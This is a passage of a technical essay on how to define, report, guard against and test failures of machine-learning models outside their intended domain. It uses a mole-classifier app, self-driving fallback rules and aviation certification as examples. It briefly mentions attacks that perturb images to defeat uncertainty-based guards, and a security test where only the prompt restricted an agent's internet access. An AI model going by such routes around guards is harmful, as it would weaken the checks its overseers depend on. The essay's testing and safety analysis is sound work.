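Critics can object that a developer who writes "out of scope" shifts the blame to users. The developer chooses the wording, benefits financially from a narrow scope, and can change the wording after a complaint. In the old phone example, the developer only had to delete one line from the manual for 25 errors to stop counting toward the error rate.

Nobody can interpret a failure report without a stated domain. If the clinic's record did not separate uploads inside the domain from those outside it, the failure rate across the 1,000 uploads would be 8.5% if every rejection were acceptable and 14.5% if every rejection counted as a failure. Neither figure would help a second clinic where fewer uploads are of cats. A reporter who calls an answer wrong also has to say what the app should have done, and for the cat that depends on whether the developer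 meant the app to handle cats.

This reply justifies stating a domain, but it doesn't show that the user is responsible for whatever happens outside it. European law separates the two questions by requiring providers to consider foreseeable misuse. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the aims of incident reporting under the Act include holding providers and, "to a degree", users accountable.

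Critics and defenders of the term could both accept that developers who use it should state the domain before the failure, keep old versions of that statement available, and publish how many inputs fall outside the domain. Publishing that number makes it harder to shift blame, because a high number is evidence that the developer knew how people were using the app. If a general-purpose language model has no written domain, the person who reports a failure can state the assumption instead, for example that the model should either give a real timetable or say that it has none.

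### What an incident report should contain

A CVE record has to identify an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. The European draft template for serious incidents has five sections, which start with administrative information and data on the system. To let a reader apply any of the three descriptions, a report on a model's failure needs more:

| Field | What to record | What it helps to judge |
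|---|---|---|
| System | model version, surrounding software, standing instructions, settings | whether others can reproduce the failure |
| Input | what the user supplied, and what reached the model | all three descriptions |
| Stated domain | the wording in force that day, including advertisements and on-screen warnings | whether the developer had promised anything |
| Output | the whole answer, its confidence, and any error message | whether the software gave a signal |
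| Correct response | the right answer, or a note that no available answer was right, and who decided this | whether the answer was wrong |
| Repeat tests | the answers after someone removes or changes the relevant part of the input | whether the input supported the answer |
| Counts | similar inputs inside and outside the domain, with right answers, wrong answers and rejections for each | how common the failure is |
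| Cause | tampering, a wrong setting, a failed upload, or unknown | who can fix it |
| Consequences | what people or tools did with the output, and any harm | how serious it was |

For an agent, the output field has to list every action in order, because the agent's behaviour can lose its basis partway through a task.

The black image shows why the input field has two parts. Suppose a nurse photographs a melanoma, but the upload fails and the app receives an array of zeros, which it labels "benign". If the report includes only the photograph, the failure looks like an ordinary error on a covered input. If it includes only the array, readers learn that the app should have rejected a foreign input, but not that the nurse had taken a valid photograph. Readers can tell that the upload failed when the report includes both.

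Patients' photographs are private, so a clinic often cannot publish the input, but it can describe the photograph and keep the original for an investigator. The clinic will also have difficulty repeating the test if the developer has updated the model and not kept the old version.

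## How the classification changes the guards around a model

After reading the clinic's record, the mole app's developer will want to prevent problems with the next cat photo. If the cat photo is classed as malformed input, the natural guard is a filter that screens photos before they reach the classifier. If the label the classifier gave the cat is classed as a baseless answer, the developer can check that the output depends on the photo. If the behaviour is classed as undefined, nobody can rely on the output for a cat, so the developer limits what any output can trigger.

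### A gate before the model

A gate examines the input and decides whether to run the classifier. It can easily catch the black image by testing for an array of zeros, so the app can report the failed upload while the patient is still in the room. That test misses a photo taken with the lens cap on, which is nearly black but contains some noise. To catch that too, the developer has to pick a minimum brightness.

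To keep the cat photograph from reaching the classifier, the developer needs a second network that distinguishes pictures of moles from other pictures. This network's task is easier than the classifier's, because anyone can label a photograph "mole" or "not a mole", but the network may still accept a photograph of a rash.

### A check that the answer depends on the photograph

For this check, the app runs the classifier on the photograph and again on a copy in which software has painted over the central mark with the surrounding colour. If the output hardly changes, the mark had little effect on it, and the app withholds the answer. Painting over the centre of an all-black failed upload changes nothing, so the check stops it even if nobody anticipated failed uploads.

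The photo of the cat can get past the guard. Suppose the classifier gives it a 0.97 probability of melanoma because of a dark round patch of fur. When the software paints over the patch, the probability drops to 0.2. This shows that the label depended on the photo, so the app displays the label.

The check also has trouble with harmless moles. Painting over one leaves bare skin, which the classifier may also call "benign" with similar confidence. Most moles are harmless, so the app would withhold many good answers. If the developer responds by checking only "melanoma" answers, a black image labeled "benign" gets through again.

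### Limits on what an output can do

With the third guard, the developer assumes that any output may be worthless and restricts its consequences instead of trying to recognise bad inputs. For example, if the model outputs "melanoma", the system may book an appointment with a dermatologist but not schedule surgery. If the model outputs "benign", the system may never cancel an appointment that a doctor has made. The cat photo then leads to one unnecessary appointment, which the receptionist will probably cancel. The patient whose image was black still sees the dermatologist if a doctor had already referred her, but if nobody had, the clinic may still send her home because of the false "benign".

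Operating systems protect computers from faulty C programs in a similar way. They give each program its own memory, so a stray write in one program normally can't damage another, even though the C standard leaves the effect of that write undefined.

| Guard | Black image | Cat | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate before the model | an exact test stops it | a second network may stop it | it also stops some good photographs |
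| dependence check | stopped, because the output doesn't change | passes if the label depends on the fur | it doubts many correct "benign" answers |
| limits on effects | "benign" cannot cancel an appointment | "melanoma" can only book one | the limits also apply to correct answers |

The last drawback can be serious. If the clinic bought the app to save dermatologists' time, a rule against cancelling appointments after a "benign" result removes much of the time saved. A developer who can build a reliable gate can set looser limits.

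### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1% of uploads lie outside the intended domain, and the gate catches 95% of these but wrongly stops 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 uploads, the gate stops 95 of the 100 outside the domain and 495 of the 9,900 photographs within it. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

In general, if a share π of inputs is foreign, and the gate stops a share s of those and a share f of the others, the share of correct alarms is

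πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If 10% of uploads were foreign, as in the clinic's record, 68% of the same gate's alarms would be correct. If half were foreign, 95% would be. Researchers often test detectors on such an even mixture. In *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, Gorbett and Blanchard trained one linear classifier on a network's internal activity and output probabilities to detect foreign, corrupted, adversarial and misclassified images together. It reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on ImageNet, but with equal numbers of erroneous and correctly classified images. These scores show that the signal exists, but they don't measure how often an alarm would be correct in a clinic.

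Stopping all 100 foreign uploads would raise the share of the gate's alarms that are right only from 16% to 17%. To make half of them right, the developer would have to reduce the share of good photographs the gate stops from 5% to just under 1%. A second gate that checks only the stopped photographs could do this. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% would be right. But two networks trained on similar photographs will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

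### What a false alarm costs

An alarm that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. The gate stops 5.2 good photographs for every foreign one, so it is worth using if letting a foreign one through is more than 5.2 times as bad as stopping a good one. This is plausible in the clinic, because labelling a rash "benign" may delay its treatment for weeks. If a nurse needs a minute to take another photograph, the 495 false alarms per 10,000 uploads take about eight hours of work.

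A car's software makes such decisions far more often. At ten camera images a second, it checks 36,000 in an hour of driving, and a gate that wrongly stops 5% of them would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Braking hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a collision, so a false alarm may be as dangerous as the unfamiliar object the gate was meant to detect.

The developer can require five alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 90 hours. But successive images are almost identical, so an odd reflection that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next thirty. Waiting for five images also takes about half a second, during which a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels 15 metres.

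### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the system has a *fallback*, meaning something better to do than answer. The system can hand over to a person, switch to a simpler controller, or stop. A network can also learn a cautious default, as Kang and colleagues' network did when it abstained more often on noisy images.

Handing a decision to a person works well in the clinic, where a dermatologist can look at the mole next week, but the person in a car may be asleep. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal dated 1 October 2026 from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road-safety organisation. Under it, when a user of certain automated cars asks to switch the system off, the system may begin handing back control only if it can determine that the user is available to drive.

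A simpler controller might use only lane markings and radar to keep the car in its lane and slow it down. Engineers can analyse such a program much more thoroughly than a large network. The controller helps only if it still works in the conditions that made the main system fail. If fog hides the road from the camera, a controller that needs the same camera to find the lane markings will fail too.

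A car can stop safely in a parking space but not in a tunnel or on a level crossing, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air at all. A car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour and slowing at 4 metres per second squared takes almost 8 seconds and 117 metres to stop, and something has to steer it throughout. Stopping can be unsafe even for the clinic, if it rejects a photograph of a melanoma and sends the patient home without an appointment.

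### Leaving the design domain on the road

For road vehicles, "fallback" covers the response both to a system failure and to leaving the operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for, such as motorways in daylight. It should end in a *minimal risk condition*, usually with the car stopped in a reasonably safe place.

According to a text on driver-assistance systems in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without the driver's help. If the domain is read as a contract, the manufacturer takes on the whole driving task within it. For a system designed for sunny motorways, that includes handling a mattress on the road, even if nothing in the training data resembles it, because drivers do meet such things there.

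China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires the fallback for new vehicle types from July 2027. A Level 3 system drives itself but may need a person to take over. If the person doesn't, the vehicle must perform a "minimum risk maneuver", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system must be able to change lanes during this maneuver, so one that can only brake in its current lane does not meet the standard.

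International rules for automated driving systems are nearly complete. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts, one for each of the international agreements on vehicle rules. A United Nations notice (2026) states that one of them, draft Regulation No. 185, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to its agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, and to monitor and report the systems' performance on the road.

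The drafters have also had to decide what to call a successful fallback. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker, since a mitigated risk need not be the smallest one available. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, commented that the draft required no report when a vehicle reached that condition but had stopped in an unsafe place, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could then have counted a car stopped across a level crossing as a successful fallback. A gate's record has the same weakness if it shows how many inputs were rejected but not what happened to the patients afterwards.

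The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). A later amendment defined automated valet parking as a feature for parking within an operational design domain, with or without equipment such as location markers in the car park. If a system needs the markers, a car park without them is outside its domain, even if the car's cameras capture nothing unusual there.

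### Design domain and unfamiliar input in aviation

The garage is an example of leaving the design domain without any out-of-distribution input. Aviation engineers also treat the two as separate problems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, lists "specifiability" and "data quality and representativeness" as different challenges. A team can fail to write down what a system is for, or write it down fully and then collect data that don't cover it. The white paper discusses the system around the model under a third heading, "resilience".

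*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* describes a network that uses a camera picture to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway and the angle between its nose and that line. Suppose the design domain covers two runways, by day and at dusk, but the training pictures show the second runway only by day. A picture of the second runway at dusk is still inside the design domain. The thesis discusses whether such an input should count as out-of-distribution even if the network handles it well.

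Suppose the aircraft approaches a third runway that looks just like the first but is outside the design domain. An OOD detector will probably not raise an alarm, because nothing in the picture is unusual. Checking the aircraft's satellite position against a list of approved runways would reveal the problem. An aircraft therefore needs both a rule-based check of the listed conditions and a learned check for unfamiliar pictures. Their alarms also call for different responses, because the position check can warn the crew minutes before the aircraft arrives, while the learned check can only raise an alarm once the unfamiliar picture appears.

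The thesis describes early work by both large regulators. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned to begin with systems that assist or work with people, and to reach fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. With an assistance system, the pilot is the fallback. In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration published a report on landing with a single camera. The system used a network that also estimated its own uncertainty. That estimate is a check on the picture, so the crew can't use it to find out whether the runway is approved.

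### A sanitizer for neural networks

C programmers use a *sanitizer* to catch undefined behaviour while a program runs. The compiler adds checks to the program, such as a test before each division that the divisor isn't zero. In 2023, *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang) applied the idea to neural networks compiled into stand-alone programs. The tool adds checks for abnormal activity inside the network and has two versions.

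The forward version runs the training images through the network and records the normal range of each neuron's output for each class. In use, it counts how many neurons leave their range and raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. The backward version measures the difference between the network's output and an even split between all classes, then calculates how sensitive that difference is to small changes in the last layer's weights. It raises an alarm if this sensitivity is unusually large or small compared with that for training images.

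Chen and colleagues tested three networks trained on CIFAR-10. They gave the forward version photographs with patches of random noise and the backward version chest X-rays. They call the X-rays "undefined" inputs because the networks have no class for them.

| Network | Forward: noisy images missed | Forward: normal images stopped | Backward: X-rays missed | Backward: normal images stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
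| ResNet50 | 10.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 6.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.1% | 2.5% | 77.8% | 9.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 55.0% | 6.7% |

The forward version did well on damaged images, but the backward version missed most of the X-rays. Chen and colleagues explain that undefined images often share colours and shapes with the training images. This is convincing for a fish and a dog, but less so for an X-ray when the training images are small colour photographs of cars and animals. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were X-rays, the backward check on ResNet50 would stop 35 of them along with 605 of the 9,900 normal images, so about 5% of the images it stopped would be X-rays. A rival method, ViM, missed only 25% of the X-rays on the same network but stopped 13% of the normal images, so about 5% of the images it stopped would be X-rays too.

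The forward checks roughly doubled the average running time. Chen and colleagues report that the backward version, with all their optimisations, made the programs 34% faster than unprotected ones. The gain comes from *quantisation*, which replaces precise numbers in the network with small integers and would speed up an unprotected program too. Compared with quantised programs without checks, the backward check added only 2% to 8% to the running time. But quantisation made the forward version less reliable. With the recommended settings, it missed 21% to 50% of the noisy images.

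OBSAN is engineered like a C sanitizer. In both cases the compiler inserts the checks, the developer doesn't have to rewrite anything, and the program runs more slowly. But a C sanitizer tests a condition stated in the language standard, so a division that passes the test really does have a nonzero divisor. No document states which internal activity is valid for a network, so an out-of-domain input such as an X-ray may still pass OBSAN's checks. A C sanitizer also typically halts the program, while OBSAN attaches a warning to the prediction and leaves the decision to whoever receives it. Despite its name, OBSAN therefore works more like a gate with a learned threshold than like a guard against undefined behaviour.

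Attackers can also defeat guards that rely on a model's uncertainty. Zeng, Yue and colleagues showed this in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) by slightly altering images from outside the models' intended domain until the models were confident about them.

### Guards for language models

A *topic filter* gates text by using a small classifier or a second language model to decide whether each message concerns a permitted subject. On a bus company's assistant, the filter blocks a request for a love poem, but it may also wrongly block "My dog ate my ticket." It also has to read the earlier conversation, because a follow-up such as "And on Sundays?" has no recognisable topic by itself.

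A topic filter lets through the question about a village's 1931 timetable because it is about buses. The filter checks the subject of a question, not whether the model has any basis for an answer, so it does little to prevent invented timetables. A company may still have other good reasons to keep its assistant away from poetry.

The company needs a dependence check for these. It can require the assistant to quote the timetable line it used, and have ordinary software search the company's documents for that line. If the line isn't there, the assistant invented it. The search doesn't show whether a genuine line answers the question, so a quotation from the 1961 timetable would pass.

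A missing attachment is easier to detect, because the chat software can count the files that arrived. If a form requires an X-ray and none is attached, the software can stop before sending the question to the model. In free conversation, it also has to recognise that "What does this show?" refers to an image. Such a check would have caught the missing images in the tests by Asadi and colleagues.

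Counting files doesn't catch a wrong or black image. Miah and colleagues found that asking the more capable models to classify the image first helps in those cases. Training models to decline has its own base-rate problem. The best figures that Ahmed and colleagues reported were answering 3% of the time when the image is blank or wrong, and declining 3.5% of valid images. Even a model that achieved both would be right in only 22% of its refusals in a clinic where 1% of images are blank or wrong.

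Agents most need limits on effects, because their outputs are actions. The company can restrict its assistant's access to the bookings database and require a customer to confirm every refund. The software around the model has to enforce these limits. In Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, only the prompt ruled out internet access.

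## How the classification changes testing

The developer has to test the classifier and its guards before a clinic uses them. Photographs with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, so testers often make new ones by altering old ones. Suppose a program brightens a photograph of a harmless mole until it is almost white, and the classifier answers "melanoma". The program records a bug because the original mole was benign. But if nobody can see the mole any more, "benign" would have no basis either. On the rejection view, the bug is that nothing rejected the photograph. On the baseless-answer view, either label would be a bug. On the undefined-behaviour view, there is no bug unless the manual covers overexposed photographs.

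### Generated tests that people cannot label

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often test generators produce invalid inputs. They call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the available labels.

The researchers compared five programs that generate test images. Two alter the pixels of an existing image, two use a network that produces new images, and one, DeepJanus, redraws a digit as curves and bends them. Each program had to find images that a classifier got wrong. Each produced 100 images from handwritten fives, 100 from fives on house numbers and, except for DeepJanus, 20 from the ImageNet class "pizza". The researchers then recruited 220 people online and showed each image to two of them, who either chose a label or marked the image as outside the domain.

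| Images | Valid, according to people | Valid images that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 96% | 79% |
| house numbers | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 88% | 93% |

These are averages across the programs. The last column matters because a program can change a 5 so much that it becomes a 6, and then record an error when the classifier correctly answers "6". For house numbers, people accepted 90% of the images from one program, Sinvad, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so only about 8% of the errors it recorded were real.

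The percentages of valid images exclude every image on which the two people disagreed. For house numbers, both accepted 296 of the 500 images, both rejected 70, and they disagreed about 134. If an image is valid only when people can label it confidently, the 134 are arguably invalid, and the valid share falls from 81% to 59%.

The definition also fits moles poorly. A dermatologist often can't diagnose a mole confidently from a photograph, and the true label comes from examining the tissue in a laboratory. A tester who kept only confidently labelled images might discard the pale melanoma, which is one of the most useful tests. Testers would do better to ask people only whether the picture shows a mole, and to take the diagnosis from the laboratory.

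### What automatic validators check

Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and reject any image that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with human judgments in 78% of cases.

That agreement is weaker than it sounds because most of the images were valid. A rule that accepted every image would have matched people about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way. Of the 95 images that both people rejected, DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. House numbers that DeepJanus had redrawn in black and white made up 30 of those 40 DAIV rejections and all 29 of the SelfOracle ones. The validators also rejected all 46 redrawn house numbers that people accepted.

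The mismatch arises because people judge a picture by what it shows, while the validators compare it with the training distribution. The validators could reject a handwritten digit just because its background was not completely black. ImageNet photographs contain a huge variety of textures and shapes, and the validators accepted every image generated for that dataset, including patchworks in which people recognised no object.

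Such a filter can also remove the tests a developer needs most. According to *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), recent studies define invalid inputs as those under-represented in the training data. By that definition, a photo of a mole taken with a new phone is invalid, even though it has a correct label. The paper's method combines several measures of image quality and similarity with active learning, in which software chooses the images for people to label next. It did significantly better than validators that use a single measure.

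### Why invalid tests can look useful

Testers of ordinary programs often measure *coverage*, the share of the code that their tests run. One similar measure for neural networks records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides each range into equal sections, and calculates the share of sections that the tests reach.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, split this coverage into the parts that valid and invalid images reached. For one network that reads house numbers, the valid images from a generator called DeepXplore covered 30.7% of the sections, and all its images together covered 46.8%. About a third of the coverage therefore came only from invalid images, so a tester who aims for high coverage has a reason to generate them.

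To avoid this, distribution-aware testing keeps generated inputs close to the training data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) concludes that such tests find more meaningful faults but cannot guarantee that a network is safe.

### Validity in recent fuzzing research

*Fuzzing*, which means altering inputs automatically in search of failures, is easier to do well when somebody has written down which inputs are valid. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write correct programs and specifications. In one task, a program converts a list of binary digits into a number, on the condition that every digit is 0 or 1. The researchers run a reference program on valid lists to get the right outputs. They don't run it on [1, 2, 1], but keep that list as a test input that a correct specification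 must exclude. The list therefore has no expected output, as on the undefined-behaviour view, but the specification is expected to reject it, as on the rejection view.

Deep learning libraries also check their inputs, and *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) used the results of those checks to train a classifier to recognize valid inputs. Using the classifier raised the share of generated inputs that passed the checks from 29.1% to 60.7%. The mole app's developer can't get labels this way, because no existing code can determine whether a picture shows a mole.

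Recent fuzzers for image classifiers differ in how they handle validity. In *XMutant*, Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the failures their tool had found, and these people rated about 90% of the inputs as valid and about 70% as keeping their original label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) changed a setting that pulls generated images towards an average image. The share of handwritten digits that people accepted rose from 44% to 80%, but the images became less varied. These two shares come from only 25 images each, but they suggest that a generator's validity rate depends partly on how the tester adjusts the generator.

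In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) take images that a network classifies correctly and change the brightness or add fog, rain or blur. They count every altered image that the network misclassifies as a *corner case*, a rare input that exposes a fault. They set no strict limit on how much the pixels may change, because fog can alter a whole picture and still leave a traffic sign readable.

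Vekariya and colleagues collected about 1.5 million corner cases. Retraining on some of these images raised average accuracy on others from about 3% to 80%. They publish a validity report with a sample of the images, but they count an image as a corner case whether or not a person could still read it. If fog has hidden a sign completely, retraining rewards the network for naming a sign that the picture doesn't show, and its test score rises because it has learned to give a baseless answer.

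### Passing under the rejection view

On the rejection view, the app passes if it rejects foreign inputs and answers intended ones. The tester has to check both, because an app that rejected everything would pass every test that uses a foreign input.

Pairs of inputs on either side of a written limit are especially informative. If the manual requires photographs to show a single mole, the tester can upload one photograph with one mole and another with two. If it requires a sharp picture, the tester can blur a photograph step by step and ask a dermatologist at which step she can no longer judge the mole. The app should start rejecting the photographs at about the same step.

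The tester should also use kinds of foreign picture that the developer did not use to build the gate, such as coffee stains.

### Passing under the baseless-answer view

The tester removes or replaces the relevant part of the input, and the app passes if its answer changes accordingly or if it gives no answer. When the photograph is missing, the app should not answer. Asadi and colleagues tested vision-language models without images, and the models mostly answered anyway.

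A replacement test needs two photographs that are as alike as possible but show moles with different confirmed diagnoses. The tester should require the app to label both correctly, not just differently. An app that chose its labels by tossing a coin would give different answers for half of such pairs, but it would label both photographs correctly in only a quarter of them.

The answer should also stay the same when the tester edits out something irrelevant, such as a ruler.

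### Passing under the undefined-behaviour view

On the undefined-behaviour view, no output for a foreign input is wrong, so the tester has no expected output to compare the result with. She can still test whether foreign inputs reach the classifier, for instance by watching nurses use the app for a week.

She can also test the limits on what an output can do, without using any out-of-domain pictures. She replaces the classifier with a dummy program that returns "melanoma", "benign", an impossible confidence of 1.7 or nothing. The booking system passes if it never cancels a doctor's appointment. A few dozen dummy outputs cover most of what the classifier could return, whatever picture it received. An agent has far too many possible actions to test this way, so its tester has to concentrate on each tool's permissions.

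Testers can also retrain the classifier with several random seeds and compare the copies on the same foreign inputs, as D'Amour and colleagues did. Disagreement identifies answers that could change with the next update, though on this view it is not a bug. A small number of copies can miss the disagreement. If one seed in ten produces a different label for a photograph, ten copies will all agree about 35% of the time, and the tester needs 29 copies for a 95% chance of seeing a difference.

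Testers of ordinary code use a similar signal. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) treats a generated input as invalid and discards it if more than 5% of the results are inconsistent.

### What 300 successful tests can show

Suppose the app rejects all 300 cat photographs in a test. If it really missed 1% of such photographs, the chance of 300 rejections in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, after n tests without a failure, the upper limit p satisfies

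(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a p of roughly 3/n when n is large. A single miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 photographs show only 30 cats, with ten photographs of each, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, for which the limit is almost 10%. The limit also applies only to photographs from the same source, so sharp portraits from a pet website are weak evidence about how the model will respond to a blurred photograph of a cat from a nurse's phone.

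An app has no single failure rate outside its intended domain, because the rate depends on the mixture of inputs tested. Suppose the app misses 50% of rashes, 5% of pockets and 1% of pets. The tester can get any overall rate between 1% and 50% by changing the mixture. She could avoid choosing a mixture by drawing arrays of pixels uniformly at random, but almost all of them would be visual noise, which nobody uploads.

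A defender of such testing can reply that a tester can test each named kind of foreign input separately, without needing one overall rate, and each clinic can weight the results by its own mix of foreign uploads. A clinic whose foreign uploads are 60% rashes, 30% pockets and 10% pets should expect the app to miss about 32% of them. If the mix is 10% rashes, 60% pockets and 30% pets, it should expect about 8%.

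The reply works for kinds that somebody has named. A clinic can also estimate how often it will meet a new kind, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. If 3 of its last 100 foreign uploads were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about 3%. The estimate depends on how finely the clinic divides the kinds, and it assumes that the clinic's uploads stay much the same. It doesn't predict how the app will respond to the new kind.

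### Measuring accuracy outside the training distribution

Some systems, such as a car without a steering wheel, have to act even on inputs they recognise as unfamiliar. Lohn (2020) therefore argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that testers also need to measure how well such systems perform on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

People often call neural networks brittle, meaning they work well within certain bounds and break outside them. Lohn questions both parts. To test whether networks break suddenly, he altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covering parts of the picture, at ten strengths each. The accuracy of five standard networks mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the decline differed between alterations. Many small patches did more damage than one large patch covering about the same area, so a tester who tried only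 the large patch would underestimate the effect of something like snow.

Within the bounds of their intended domain, even the best ImageNet classifiers in 2020 made more than one error per hundred images. Lohn calculates that a network processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding target in the aviation standards he lists. By the rule above, showing this through testing alone would take more than 100 million independent images without an error, and successive frames from one flight would not count as independent.

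Lohn proposes to sort inputs into levels, from in-distribution to very far out-of-distribution, and to set an acceptable failure rate for each. The tester also estimates how often each level will occur. Suppose 90% of the mole app's photographs are in-distribution, with an error rate of 5%, 8% are slightly unfamiliar, with a rate of 15%, and 2% are very unfamiliar, with a rate of 40%. The overall error rate is then

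0.90 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.15 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.065,

or 6.5%.

Measuring how gradually accuracy declines suits covariate shift, such as blurred photos of moles, but not semantic shift, such as photos of cats, where the mole classifier's accuracy is always zero. For cats, the tester can measure only how often the app rejects them and what happens when it doesn't.

### A test plan for the mole classifier

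Suppose the manual covers a single mole on an adult, photographed with one of twelve phones. The plan below lists the expected result for each of the five inputs.

| Input and test material | Rejection view | Baseless-answer view | Undefined-behaviour view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 20 PDF files, some renamed as images | the app shows a file-type error | the app gives no diagnosis | the app keeps running and changes no appointment |
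| (b) an array of zeros, and 50 photographs taken with the lens cap on | the app reports a failed upload | the app gives no diagnosis, but gives one when the real photograph arrives | no resulting label cancels an appointment |
| (c) photographs of 300 different cats | the app rejects them as "not a mole" | the app gives no diagnosis, even if the fur has a dark patch | "melanoma" can only book an appointment |
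| (d) 300 rashes, which a dermatologist has identified | the app rejects them and advises the nurse to ask a doctor | the app never answers "benign mole" or "melanoma" | "benign" cannot cancel an appointment |
| (e) 300 pairs of moles with different diagnoses, from a thirteenth phone | the app rejects the phone model | both labels in a pair are correct, or the app withholds them | any label is acceptable, and the tester reports how often 29 retrained copies disagree |

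The plan also needs 300 ordinary photographs from the approved phones, which the app should accept.

For (a), the tester should include a PDF that contains a good photograph of a mole. If the upload software converts the PDF, the classifier might diagnose the mole correctly. The developer has to decide beforehand whether a correct diagnosis counts as a pass.

The expected results conflict most clearly for (e). If the app correctly diagnoses both moles in a pair, it passes under the baseless-answer view but fails under the rejection view, because the manual excludes the phone. If the manual allowed any smartphone, the tester would check the promised accuracy instead. If that were 95%, she would expect about 15 errors in 300 randomly chosen photographs.

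Test (e) also takes the most time and work. If one in ten photographed moles is a melanoma, the clinic has to photograph about 3,000 moles with the new phone to get 300 melanomas, and wait for the laboratory to confirm each diagnosis. The dummy-output test for the last column takes an afternoon, so the developer can repeat it before every release.
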